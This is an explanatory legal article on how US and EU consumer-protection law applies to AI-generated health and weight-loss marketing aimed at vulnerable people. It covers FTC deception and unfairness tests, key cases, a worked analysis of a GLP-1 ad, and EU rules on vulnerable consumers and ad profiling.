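# Regulating AI-Generated Marketing Aimed at Vulnerable People: Consumer-Protection Law, Enforcement and Class Actions

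## AI-generated marketing, the people it reaches and the law that applies

AI-generated marketing is advertising whose text, images, voices or people are made wholly or partly with generative AI, software that produces new media on request. Making an ad this way is generally lawful, but consumer-protection law applies when the ad misleads buyers about something that matters to their choice, such as who recommends a product or what it does. The main US law is the decades-old Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, whatever tool the seller used. Some laws give extra protection to vulnerable consumers, who are easier to mislead or harm than most people because of age, illness, disability, money trouble or another circumstance. Sellers of health products have commercial reasons to seek out these customers, and a few explain those reasons openly.

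### How one supplement ad came about

In February 2026 Harry Chang, a content creator from New Zealand, explained on YouTube how he had made a single TikTok video that drew 1.3 million views and, by his account, earned him $67,420. *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements*, published by 404 Media, describes the steps. The video promoted Rosabella, a supplement brand owned by Ambrosia Brands. Chang copied the script from another account's video and altered it to suggest that people in Asia or Africa had long used the product. He used Veo 3, Google's video generator, to make a woman in a surgical mask who points up at a second woman speaking on a stage. He made the speaker with HeyGen, which generates talking avatars, and her voice with ElevenLabs, a voice generator, where he kept a list of voices with labels such as "ORGANIC White Southern Woman". He matched the sound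 to the picture in CapCut, a video editor.

Chang calls "elderly health" an extremely profitable niche in the United States. He usually generates older-looking people for it because viewers find someone near their own age credible, and he advises making the avatar 50 when selling to a 50-year-old. Other Rosabella videos on TikTok replace the stage speaker with a man in a lab coat, and 404 Media easily found hundreds of videos for the brand.

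Chang is an affiliate marketer, an outside advertiser who earns a fee for each sale or lead he brings to a seller. His videos link to TikTok Shop, the app's built-in store, and he receives a commission when a viewer buys. Luca Washenko, Rosabella's founder, boasted in a recruitment video that the brand had paid creators more than $400,000 in a month. The brand also advertised for salaried video editors to produce ten AI videos a day from preset scripts. Humann, a competitor that has sued Ambrosia over the videos, alleges that Ambrosia coached creators through a private channel on the chat service Discord. Ambrosia responds that Humann has alleged no facts showing that Ambrosia induced or contributed to what outsiders did.

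Sellers used fake doctors in their advertising long before they had AI tools. Media Matters, a group that monitors American media, reported in 2021 on weight-loss accounts that used stock photographs of doctors or reused one clip of a doctor nodding and smiling. AI changes the economics of this deception more than the deception itself, and three of the changes matter to anyone who has to act against such an ad.

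Creating a fake person now costs very little. The nodding doctor could not speak, and an investigator could recognise him from one ad to the next. An AI-generated doctor can be given any script, age or accent, and there is no actor who might later testify about who hired him.

The number of versions has also grown. Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse* reports what seven newsrooms found when they investigated Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian seller of health apps. Just seven Facebook pages linked to the company ran at least 135,669 ads on Meta's platforms. In a sample of more than 30,000 ads, over 3,000 quoted the same invented endocrinologist, "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman", who appeared with at least 40 different faces. Many of those faces were AI-generated, stock images or unverifiable, so AI accounts for only part of this campaign, but an authority that wants to prove what consumers saw still has to deal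 with all the versions.

An editor who makes ten videos a day could replace a removed ad the same morning, so an order that names a particular video would achieve little. The evidence for this is weaker, because the figure of ten comes from a job listing, which states a target rather than actual output.

### Real products, scams and claims about AI

News coverage tends to use "AI scams" for three different kinds of case, which require different evidence and often have different defendants.

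Some AI-generated marketing uses false content to sell a real product, as in the cases of Rosabella and Kilo. Silverman (2026), in *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was*, describes an ad headlined "Cardiologist Warns" that cited a gynaecologist and led to an article quoting an endocrinologist and a neurologist. These doctors, none of whom existed, all recommended Beyond Body, a real diet app. Silverman and the partner newsrooms found more than 70 such personas, as well as real physicians whose names companies in the network had used without permission. Kilo reported revenue of €404.3 million for 2025 and spent more than €200 million on marketing. Customers complained of misleading subscription charges and ineffective products. These are journalists' findings, not a court's. Meta declined to comment on the record and pointed to its advertising rules.

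Such ads often reach people who are ill or anxious about their weight or age. The article about Beyond Body promised to melt "menopausal fat", and ads for Pulsetto, a device maker in which Kilo invested, offered help with symptoms of depression. A New York Times investigation found that supplement ads with AI doctors mostly target middle-aged and older American women, according to *AI假醫師攻占社群平台 推銷保健品誤導消費者* (Harry, 2026), an article in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily. *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Dupré, 2026) reported that apps for people taking GLP-1 drugs, a class of weight-loss and diabetes medicine, have used AI images of sobbing women on TikTok.

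An outright scam has no genuine product behind it. For example, someone sees an ad for an investment course, joins a WhatsApp group full of invented successful investors, and opens an account on a platform that displays fake profits. A small withdrawal may go through, which builds enough trust for a larger deposit. Posing as a bank or a government agency is also an outright scam. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). AI can supply the faces and voices for these scams. The hard part of such a case is usually finding the culprit, whereas Kilo is easy to find because it has a headquarters and audited accounts.

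The remaining kind concerns what an AI product can do, and a person may have written the whole ad. DiResta (2026) collects recent examples in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised its AI-text detector as accurate for ordinary users when the underlying model was trained mainly on academic writing. It also alleged that Air AI made unsupported income promises to small businesses and that FBA Machine guaranteed earnings from online shops run with AI software.

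The main subject here is real products sold with false AI-generated content. Scams and false claims about AI are included where the law on them also applies to these products, as it often does. For example, an advertiser must have substantiation, meaning evidence it holds before it makes a factual claim, whether it sells beetroot powder or a text detector.

### The chain of actors and the enforcers

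Several businesses stand between the person who writes the prompt and the person who pays, though one firm can fill more than one role.

| Actor | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Offers the product under its own brand and takes the revenue | Ambrosia Brands, with Rosabella |
| Affiliate marketer | Advertises from outside for a fee per sale or lead | Harry Chang |
| Ad agency | Designs ads or buys space for a seller | A studio that delivers finished videos |
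| AI tool maker | Supplies the software that generates text, faces or voices | HeyGen, ElevenLabs |
| Platform | Sells and displays advertising space online | Meta, TikTok |
| Payment processor | Moves the buyer's money to the seller | Paddle |
| White-label supplier | Provides what another firm sells under its brand | A factory that fills capsules for several brands |

American authorities have pursued companies that help sellers as well as the sellers themselves. In 2025 Paddle agreed to pay $5 million to settle FTC allegations that it had facilitated deceptive tech-support schemes. Two lead generators, companies that gather potential customers for others, agreed to pay a combined $145 million over the marketing of health plans. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) to the Senate describes both settlements. AI tool makers are harder to pursue. In December 2025 the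 FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose software could write customer reviews. According to DiResta, the commissioners reasoned that nobody had alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, or that it knew or had reason to know that its users would break the law with the tool.

The FTC is the main federal enforcer against deceptive advertising in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and the safety and labelling of supplements, and it can treat a supplement as an unapproved drug if the seller promises that it will cure a disease. State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer laws, sometimes in joint cases with the FTC. In the European Union, national authorities apply common rules on unfair commercial practices, while the European Commission coordinates their work and supervises the largest platforms. Britain divides the work between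 the Competition and Markets Authority, a government body with legal powers, and the Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry funds and which rules on individual ads. In Australia, the enforcer is the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. Consumers who bought the product and competitors such as Humann can also sue.

### What a case can achieve

Most actions against advertisers are civil. The authority or claimant asks a court for an order or for money, usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, and cannot send anyone to prison. In a criminal case, a public prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, generally including an intent to defraud. The FTC has only civil powers, but it passes evidence to prosecutors. In 2019 it sued the operators of 8 Figure Dream Lifestyle, a marketing scheme that appealed to retirees with talk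 of golden years. Criminal prosecutions followed, and the FTC (2025) reported that three ringleaders received prison sentences of 22 to 36 months. The last sentence came almost six years after the civil suit.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A court can issue a temporary one within days, before any trial. When the FTC sued an alleged debt-relief scheme that mainly targeted older people, the court issued a temporary restraining order that halted it. The individual defendants later agreed to hand over assets worth about $12.8 million.

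Redress is money returned to the consumers who lost it. The FTC alleged that AH Media Group used "free trials" of cosmetics and supplements to sign people up for costly subscriptions, and it has returned more than $5 million to them. Refunds have become harder to win since 2021, when the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the basis of most earlier refunds, does not let courts award money. The agency now relies mainly on Section 19, which it describes as more limited and uses when a seller has broken a specific rule.

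A civil penalty goes to the state as punishment. It is often a set amount per violation, so when a seller has run thousands of ad variants, the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. The sum announced in a case, whether or not it is a penalty, can be more than the defendants have to pay. The proposed settlement with FBA Machine includes a $15.7 million judgment, but part of it is suspended because the defendants showed they could not pay it.

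### Reported losses by age and contact method

Americans reported a record $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the FTC in 2025, up from $12.5 billion in 2024, according to AARP, an advocacy organisation for people over 50. People aged 60 and over reported about $3 billion of the 2025 losses, five times their 2020 total.

Older people report losing money less often than younger adults, but they lose more when it happens. Almazora (2026), in *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*, reports that, after adjustment for population, people 60 and over were 14% less likely than younger adults to report a loss. Their median loss was about $900, and the median for those 80 and over was $2,000. Losses above $100,000 made up 6% of older adults' loss reports but 70% of the dollars lost. Older adults were more likely to report losing money to some schemes, including fake tech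 support, where they were more than four times as likely as younger adults to do so. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* gives FTC figures, apparently for 2024, in which 51% of complainants aged 19 or under had lost money, against 21% of those 80 and over. The younger group's median loss was $189. An authority's priorities would therefore depend on whether it measured harm by the number of victims or by the amount lost.

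Scams that began on social media led to $2.1 billion in reported losses in 2025, more than for any other contact method, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). Social media accounted for the largest losses in every age group under 80, while people 80 and over lost more to phone scams. Social media was the starting point for 40% of loss reports from people aged 18 to 29 and 14% from those 80 and over. For older adults as a group, the median loss was $3,000 for phone scams and $599 for social media scams. Facebook alone accounted for about $794 million in losses across all ages, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026). More than 40% of the people who lost money through social media had ordered something they saw in an ad, and most of them said it never arrived.

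All of this rests on complaints, and few victims complain. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about businesses. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only about 46% of the 2025 fraud reports gave an age. The FTC estimates that older adults actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, a range that is wide mostly because so little is known about underreporting.

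Other databases differ from the FTC's, apparently because different people report to each. The FBI, which collects reports of internet crime, recorded $7.7 billion in losses among people 60 and over in 2025, according to Fox News, more than twice the FTC's figure. BBB (2026), the Better Business Bureau's research arm, found that among people who reported scams, those 65 and over were the most likely of any age group to have lost money, the opposite of the FTC's ranking.

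Data on AI are even poorer. Novak (2026) notes in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* that the FTC's October 2026 report on older adults has none. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, but the Federation is an advocacy group, and its study scales up complaints to the FBI to allow for unreported losses.

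The gap is probably widest for real products promoted by invented doctors. A buyer who receives the capsules or the app and never learns that the doctor was fake has no reason to report a fraud. Someone who does complain may describe a subscription that was hard to cancel, with nothing in the complaint to connect it to an AI-generated ad.

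## Deciding whether an AI-generated ad is unlawful

Since using AI in an ad is generally lawful, an investigator has to ask what message buyers would take from the ad and whether it is false, unproved or unfair. American and European law assess this differently and can reach different answers about the same ad.

### The US deception test

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress that remains the standard reference. An ad is deceptive if it contains a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choice. Because an ad only has to be likely to mislead, the agency does not have to find a buyer who believed it.

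The analysis starts with what the ad conveys. The ad's words state an express claim directly. Viewers infer an implied claim from the words, pictures and sound together, so the FTC judges the "net impression" of the whole ad. Listerine's label, for example, placed a line about killing germs by the million just before a line about colds and sore throats. The FTC found that together the lines conveyed that the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds. Often the commissioners can identify an implied claim from the ad itself. Otherwise they need outside evidence, such as a survey or a copy test, in which researchers show consumers the ad and ask what they understood. The FTC once dismissed a complaint that a seller of unmarked souvenirs in Alaska had led customers to think native Alaskans made them by hand, because nobody had shown that customers assumed this.

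The next question is whether a reasonable consumer would be likely to read the ad that way. A seller is not liable for every odd misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But an ad can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a seller targets a group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react. Harry Chang's advice to use a 50-year-old avatar for 50-year-old buyers would be useful evidence of whom a seller was targeting.

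The FTC generally does not act against subjective claims about taste or appearance, or against "puffery", which is exaggeration so obvious that ordinary buyers do not take it seriously. It did not accept "electronic miracle" as puffery for a television antenna because, alongside the seller's grossly exaggerated claims, the phrase would make buyers more likely to believe that the antenna was better than others.

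Finally, the point must be material. The FTC presumes materiality for express claims, for implied claims that the seller intended, and generally for claims about health, safety, effectiveness or cost. Buyers' preferences don't have to be sensible to count. If people prefer advice from a real doctor, a false impression that they are getting it can be material even when the advice is sound.

The closest precedent for AI-made images is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (1965), a case about shaving cream commercials. The commercials appeared to show the cream softening sandpaper so well that a razor could shave it, but the "sandpaper" was plexiglass with sand on it. The Court held that an undisclosed mock-up is deceptive when it gives viewers the false impression that they are watching an actual test that proves a claim. It framed the issue as arising "regardless of whether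 the product claim is itself true".

The First Circuit (1963), the appeals court that had ruled for Colgate, saw no difference between this and filming mashed potato as ice cream. The Supreme Court disagreed because the potato only stands in for the product, whereas Colgate presented the sandpaper to viewers as proof. The same distinction applies to AI-generated ads. A generated kitchen behind a bottle of capsules proves nothing about the capsules, but a generated patient whose waist shrinks on screen appears to be evidence that they work.

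### Evidence for health claims

An objective claim in an ad implies that the seller has grounds for making it. If the seller has none, the ad is deceptive even if the claim later turns out to be true, so an authority can win a case against a supplement seller without proving that the supplement does nothing.

The leading modern case on how much evidence an advertiser needs is *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2015. POM advertised that its pomegranate juice and supplements could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The company and its owners had spent more than $35 million on research, but the ads used the results selectively. In one study, ten patients with narrowed neck arteries drank the juice and nine did not. The drinkers showed a reduction of "up to 30%"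 in an indicator of arterial plaque. Two larger randomised studies, with 73 and 289 participants, found no statistically significant difference. POM kept advertising the 30% figure, including in a $1 million campaign in 2008 and 2009, and did not mention the larger studies.

The court distinguished two kinds of claim. An efficacy claim conveys that a product works, and the seller needs a reasonable basis for it. Whether the basis is reasonable depends on the type of product and claim, the benefit of a true claim, the consequences of a false one, how easily the seller could develop evidence, and what experts would expect. An establishment claim conveys that science has shown the product to work. If the ad specifies the proof, such as two clinical trials, the seller must have that proof. If the ad says only "medically proven", or uses images that clearly suggest a scientific foundation, the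 seller needs enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientists. By this reasoning, the AI-generated man in a lab coat who promotes Rosabella could raise the standard of proof even if he mentions no study.

The court accepted the FTC's finding that experts would require at least one randomised controlled trial to support claims about treating or preventing disease. Such a trial assigns people by chance to take the product or not, which helps separate its effect from other causes. The FTC did not decide how much evidence general health claims need, and its order required trials only for POM's disease claims. "Supports healthy energy" may therefore need less proof than "reverses diabetes", and supplement sellers often word their claims with this in mind. The Washington Legal Foundation (2015), an advocacy group that favours limits on regulation, argued that the ruling gives the FTC little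 support for demanding trials for every health-related claim.

POM had called some of its results "promising", "initial" or "preliminary". The FTC found that these adjectives did not change the overall impression, because the ads otherwise described the results in wholly positive terms. It said the outcome might have been different if the ads had plainly stated that the evidence was inconclusive.

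### Unfairness

A practice can be unlawful in the United States without misleading anyone. Under the FTC's policy statement (1980), a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote this test into law in 1994. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health, and a small loss to many people can qualify. Emotional harm ordinarily does not, although the FTC said it might in an extreme case where the agency could also show tangible injury.

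The FTC says it uses this power against sellers who create or exploit an obstacle to free choice, not to second-guess what people buy. One of its examples is promoting fraudulent "cures" to seriously ill cancer patients. In a 1975 case of that kind, mainly about deception, the FTC banned the ads outright instead of requiring fuller disclosure, partly because such patients are especially susceptible.

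When an ad uses a fake patient or doctor, an authority will usually find deception easier to prove than unfairness, because it does not have to weigh the injury against the benefits. Unfairness matters more when everything in the ad is true.

### The EU test and the average consumer

The EU's main law on the subject is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which member states write into their own laws. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) explains that the directive prohibits misleading actions, misleading omissions, aggressive practices and breaches of professional diligence (the standard of care that consumers can expect of an honest trader). In each case, the practice must be likely to cause the average consumer to take a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have taken.

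Accurate facts can still be a misleading action if their overall presentation is likely to deceive. A misleading omission leaves out or hides information that the average consumer needs. Courts and authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader does not. This has much the same effect as the American substantiation rule.

The directive also blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority does not need to show any effect on the average consumer. These include falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness, posing as a consumer and, since 2022, submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews or endorsements.

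Whether a practice outside the blacklist is unlawful depends heavily on who the average consumer is. EU law describes this person as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Critics have long objected that real people are less careful. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union elaborated on the concept in light of this criticism, for the first time according to the legal blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024).

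*Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) describes a dispute over an Italian bank that presented borrowers with an insurance contract at the same time as their loan contract. The insurance was optional and partly covered risks unrelated to the loan. Italy's competition authority said that this "framing" led people to see the two as a single package, and it fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice. When assessing how serious the conduct was, it noted that people who ask for loans typically need money quickly. An Italian court then asked whether the average consumer should still be understood as a perfectly rational economic actor.

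The Court of Justice replied that the average consumer had never been perfectly rational, only "reasonably" observant, and that cognitive biases, systematic errors in how people judge and choose, can impair his or her decisions. But a risk of bias does not make a practice unfair. An authority must "duly establish" that the practice materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour in the particular situation. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a high threshold and expect national courts to differ in how they apply it.

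Investigators therefore need evidence about behaviour. Sellers who test ad variants against each other may already have it, such as figures showing how many more people bought when an invented doctor appeared. The American test may also be easier to meet when an ad misleads a sizeable minority, because EU courts consider a single typical consumer unless the practice is on the blacklist or a separate standard for vulnerable groups applies.

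### A worked example: the 208-pound ad

*Weight Loss Advertisements*, a December 2025 letter from state attorneys general to Meta, describes an ad for TrimRx, one of dozens of companies that promote GLP-1 drugs on Meta's platforms. In the ad, an AI-generated model loses 208 pounds while an upbeat voice says, "Three weeks you guys, oh my gosh three weeks! This stuff works for real," and then tells viewers they need to get on TrimRx. The letter is a set of requests to Meta, not a lawsuit, and its descriptions are allegations. The table shows how an investigator might analyse the ad if those descriptions are accurate.

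| What the ad conveys | Express or implied | Evidence the seller would need | Likely result | Would "AI-generated" cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product works | Express | A randomised trial that applies to this product | Deceptive in the US without it; misleading in the EU if the seller cannot produce evidence | No |
| A real customer lost 208 pounds | Implied by the images | Records of that customer | Deceptive in the US; misleading and possibly blacklisted in the EU | Possibly, if viewers notice and understand it |
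| The loss took three weeks | Implied by the voice and images together | Dated weight records, and proof that the product caused the loss | Fails both tests | No |
| Buyers can expect something similar | Implied | Data on what customers generally achieve | Fails both tests | No |
| Viewers need the product | Express | None if this is mere encouragement; medical evidence if viewers take it as advice | Probably lawful alone | Not relevant |
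| There are no important risks or limits | Implied by silence | Evidence of safety, or a clear disclosure | Depends on what else the ad discloses | No |

The claim about three weeks shows why the whole ad matters. According to the letter, nobody in the ad says that the model lost 208 pounds in three weeks. The speaker mentions the three weeks, and the weight loss appears in the images. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Pushes Meta to Act on Misleading AI Weight Loss* (2025), a press release from one of the letter's signatories, combines the two and describes a model "losing 208 pounds in three weeks". TrimRx could reply that the speaker is just excited after three weeks of treatment and that the images show a longer period. That reading is possible, but it would not help the company if a significant minority of reasonable viewers understood the ad as Maryland did.

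The company might also argue that no reasonable person would believe a loss of 208 pounds in three weeks, which is almost ten pounds a day. This puffery defence has some merit, since a more absurd claim should fool fewer people. But the ad uses a specific number and the words "for real", and it is aimed at people who want to lose weight. The FTC said of an earlier diet product that promises of weight loss without dieting were "the Siren's call" to such buyers. Viewers who doubt the number may still conclude that the drug causes fast, dramatic weight loss, which the seller would also have to substantiate. A copy test would measure how many viewers draw that conclusion.

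The claim TrimRx would have the best chance of defending is that its product works, because the FDA has approved some GLP-1 drugs for obesity. But according to the state attorneys general, most companies advertising these drugs on Meta sell compounded versions, which pharmacies mix themselves and which the FDA has not reviewed for safety or effectiveness. Their formulations can differ considerably from those of the approved drugs, so a seller would need to show that a trial of the approved drug also applies to its own product, and even then the rest of the ad would still fail.

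Consumers would expect similar results because the ad is a testimonial. The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* advised that consumers will read a testimonial about a product's key attribute as showing what buyers generally achieve, so one real customer who had lost 208 pounds would not be enough to substantiate the ad. The letter also mentions an ad by another seller, Mochi, that claims an average loss of 36 pounds. Mochi would have to substantiate its average too, but that figure is only about a sixth of the one in the TrimRx ad.

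An authority could also claim that the ad was unfair if it showed that buyers had lost money or run health risks. Viewers could hardly avoid the injury by spotting the AI, since the attorneys general say that one comparable clip is difficult to identify as AI-generated without repeated viewing. But the authority would have more to prove and little to gain unless its deception claim was weak. In the EU, the ad would be simpler to challenge, because member states must prohibit advertising of prescription medicines to the public.

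Labeling this ad "AI-generated" would do little to keep it from misleading viewers, who could still take the images as an illustration of real results. A statement that the person shown is not a customer would be more relevant. The 2009 version of the FTC's endorsement guides, since revised, called for advertisers who presented "actual consumers" to use real ones or clearly disclose that they had not. Neither disclosure would prove that the drug works or that anyone lost 208 pounds.

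An accurate disclosure also does not always correct a false impression. According to the FTC's 1983 statement, people may see only the headline, and fine print may not correct a misleading one. Experiments with AI labels raise similar doubts, although they did not test ads like this one. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) found that deepfake videos still influenced people who believed the warning and knew the video was fake. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a review of research on labels, describes a study in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images. But they also made people more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images.

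### Free speech and the harder cases

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict truthful advertising. It does not protect misleading ads, so the government may ban them entirely. If an ad is truthful and concerns a lawful activity, a restriction must pass the rest of the test in *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case. The government must have a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary. Courts interpret this last requirement as a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose, so the government need not choose the least restrictive rule possible.

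In *POM Wonderful*, the FTC had ordered the company to have two randomised trials before making any future disease claim. The D.C. Circuit upheld a requirement of one trial, because the company's past claims had been misleading without that level of proof. It rejected the blanket requirement of two because a single large, well-designed trial might convince every expert in the field, and banning POM from mentioning such a trial would deprive consumers of useful and truthful information.

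An invented doctor who makes a true statement is the easiest of the hard cases. Suppose an AI-generated cardiologist says that regular walking lowers blood pressure and then recommends a supplement. The statement about walking is true, but the ad also conveys that a real cardiologist endorses the product. The FTC treats opinions as deceptive if they misrepresent the qualifications of the person giving them, and its *Expert endorsements* (2014) requires anyone presented as an expert to have the relevant expertise. *Colgate-Palmolive* also makes it hard to argue that false proof is harmless when the underlying claim is true.

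A seller could respond that viewers are used to actors in white coats and that good advice harms nobody. That defense would work for a cartoon doctor, whom nobody would mistake for a real one, but it is much weaker for a lifelike figure with a name and a medical title, because the seller presumably chose a doctor to gain the trust people place in doctors. An order against the fake cardiologist would also deprive the public of little information, since the company could still use its own name to tell people about walking. A separate FTC rule on fake reviews and testimonials may apply.

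An ad that shows an idealised body without stating a result is harder to classify. An image of a generated model that a clothing company uses only to set a mood resembles the mashed potato, but one that shows how a dress fits conveys something about the dress. A slim body beside a bottle of diet pills may imply that the pills produce such a body, but the Alaskan souvenirs case suggests that the FTC might need a copy test to prove that the ad implies this.

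The attorneys general object more broadly that weight-loss ads exploit people's insecurity about their bodies. That harm may be real, but a deception case requires a false belief, and emotional impact alone will not normally make an ad unfair. A broader rule against images that make people feel inadequate would affect much of fashion and fitness advertising, and officials would have to decide which bodies were acceptable. But under the narrower law, an advertiser can benefit from people's insecurity without making a claim that an authority could test.

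The hardest case is a personalised message that is accurate but timed to a moment of distress. For example, a lender's software might infer from someone's activity that he has just missed a rent payment, and send him a correctly priced loan offer at midnight. A deception case would need a material omission, such as a hidden fee. Unfairness fits better, since the FTC's statement covers undue influence over highly susceptible buyers. But the FTC wrote in a footnote that it uses this authority only against "substantial coercive-like practices and significant consumer injury". One message that the recipient can delete probably doesn't meet that standard, but repeated messages that push him into a ruinous loan might. The FTC cited the ban on harassing late-night calls by debt collectors as a comparison for extreme cases.

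European law is better suited to the midnight offer. When deciding whether a practice is aggressive, an authority must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A lender might argue that it was unaware of the missed rent because only its software had processed that information, and it is unclear how a court would treat that defence. Under *Compass Banca*, the authority would also have to show that the timing materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour. A much higher acceptance rate among people in distress would be evidence of this but not proof, because people who need money are also more likely to accept a good loan.

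The main argument against a general ban on well-timed truthful offers is that the same software could offer cheaper refinancing or debt advice on the night when someone most needs it. In the United States, such a ban would also have to pass the *Central Hudson* test for limits on commercial speech, and the government would need evidence that timing itself causes harm. A rule limited to harmful products or repeated pressure would have a better chance, but it would miss some manipulation that causes no measurable loss.

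### Common mistakes

Treating AI use as deceptive in itself repeats an error that the FTC made with Colgate. The FTC's first order could have forbidden every undisclosed simulation in a television commercial, and the appeals court set it aside as too broad. The order that courts eventually upheld covered only simulations presented as proof.

The opposite mistake is to check each sentence separately and clear the ad because none is false. This approach would have let POM defend the accurate figures from its small study, and it would miss the three-week claim in the TrimRx ad.

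Investigators can also try to prove more than they need to. They do not have to show that a seller intended to deceive. The D.C. Circuit noted that liability is strict when the FTC seeks only an order to stop, although knowledge can matter when it wants money from an individual. A money-back guarantee does not excuse a deceptive ad. An authority also does not have to analyse every variant of an ad. The FTC's complaint against POM identified 43 ads and other promotional items, and a majority of commissioners found 36 of them false or misleading. But the FTC said that the 19 on which its administrative judge had also ruled against POM would have been enough to justify the order. Against a company like Kilo, with more than 135,000 ads, solid evidence on a smaller set is likely to be more useful than trying to cover them all.

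An ad that breaks a platform's rules may still be lawful. Much of the attorneys general's letter concerns Meta's own policies, which restrict side-by-side comparisons and body close-ups in weight-loss ads. A genuine before-and-after photograph of a typical customer could violate those policies without misleading anyone.

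## Using laws that protect vulnerable consumers

The general tests for whether an ad is misleading or unfair consider its effect on a typical consumer. Some laws adjust those tests for people who are easier to mislead, others ban certain ways of targeting them, and some American states let courts order a seller to pay more when the victim is old or disabled. These laws must define who counts as vulnerable. Some list fixed groups, such as children, people over 65 or people with a disability, while others use a person's situation, such as illness, debt or grief.

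Membership of a fixed group is easier to prove than vulnerability caused by a buyer's situation. A birth date or medical record is normally enough, so the claimant can concentrate on the ad. But an age limit covers a retired accountant who reads every contract and excludes a desperate borrower of 40. A claimant who relies on the buyer's situation generally has to show what the buyer was going through when the ad appeared, that it affected the buyer's judgement, and that the seller knew about it or should have foreseen it. The seller's knowledge is usually the hardest to prove, because the evidence is in the seller's own targeting data.

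### The vulnerable-consumer test in force in the EU

Article 5(3) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to a practice that is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group, whose members are particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The trader must also have been able to foresee this. An authority that establishes these points judges the ad from the perspective of the group's average member instead of the average consumer.

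This helps most when an ad is crude. Suppose a supplement seller shows older Europeans an AI-generated doctor whose lips are slightly out of sync with the voice. The seller could argue that a reasonably observant consumer would notice, but that argument fails if the average member of the older group would not. Advice like Harry Chang's, to match the avatar's age to the buyer's, would help prove that the seller foresaw who would be persuaded. The authority still has to show that the ad was likely to change the average group member's decision, since the directive contains no presumption that older people believe what they see.

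The directive's list of characteristics that make consumers vulnerable does not include debt or bereavement. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the European Commission treats the list as open and accepts that vulnerability can depend on context, but the guidance does not bind courts. A lender accused of exploiting debtors could argue that the directive never mentions them. The rule on aggressive practices is probably a safer basis for such a case because it covers knowingly exploiting a serious misfortune.

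### Limits on profiling for ads

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, restricts how platforms target ads. Its two main limits concern profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person from personal data. Article 28(2) bans ads based on profiling with a user's data when the platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Article 26(3) bans ads based on profiling with the special categories of data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which include health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) points out that the Court of Justice has extended these categories to data from which someone could infer such a characteristic. A record that a user keeps reading about depression may therefore count as health data.

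An authority that relies on these bans does not have to show that the ad was false or that anybody lost money. But the bans apply to platforms, not sellers, and they do not cover ads that a platform places based on a video's topic. Being over 60 or in debt is not a special category, so neither ban by itself stops a platform from using profiles to advertise supplements to pensioners or loans to people in debt.

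The Act does not define "reasonable certainty", but the phrase requires more than a suspicion and less than proof. A platform that holds a user's date of birth or the result of an age check would meet this standard, while one whose software estimates that a user is "probably 13 to 24" could argue that it did not. Platforms have no duty to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor, so the standard applies to the information they already hold. This protects privacy, but it also puts a company that avoids learning its users' ages in a safer legal position than one that checks.

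Outsiders can rarely see how a platform selected an audience. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concluded that the Digital Services Act has so far failed to increase transparency about how well large platforms prevent their advertising systems from causing harm.

### Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act

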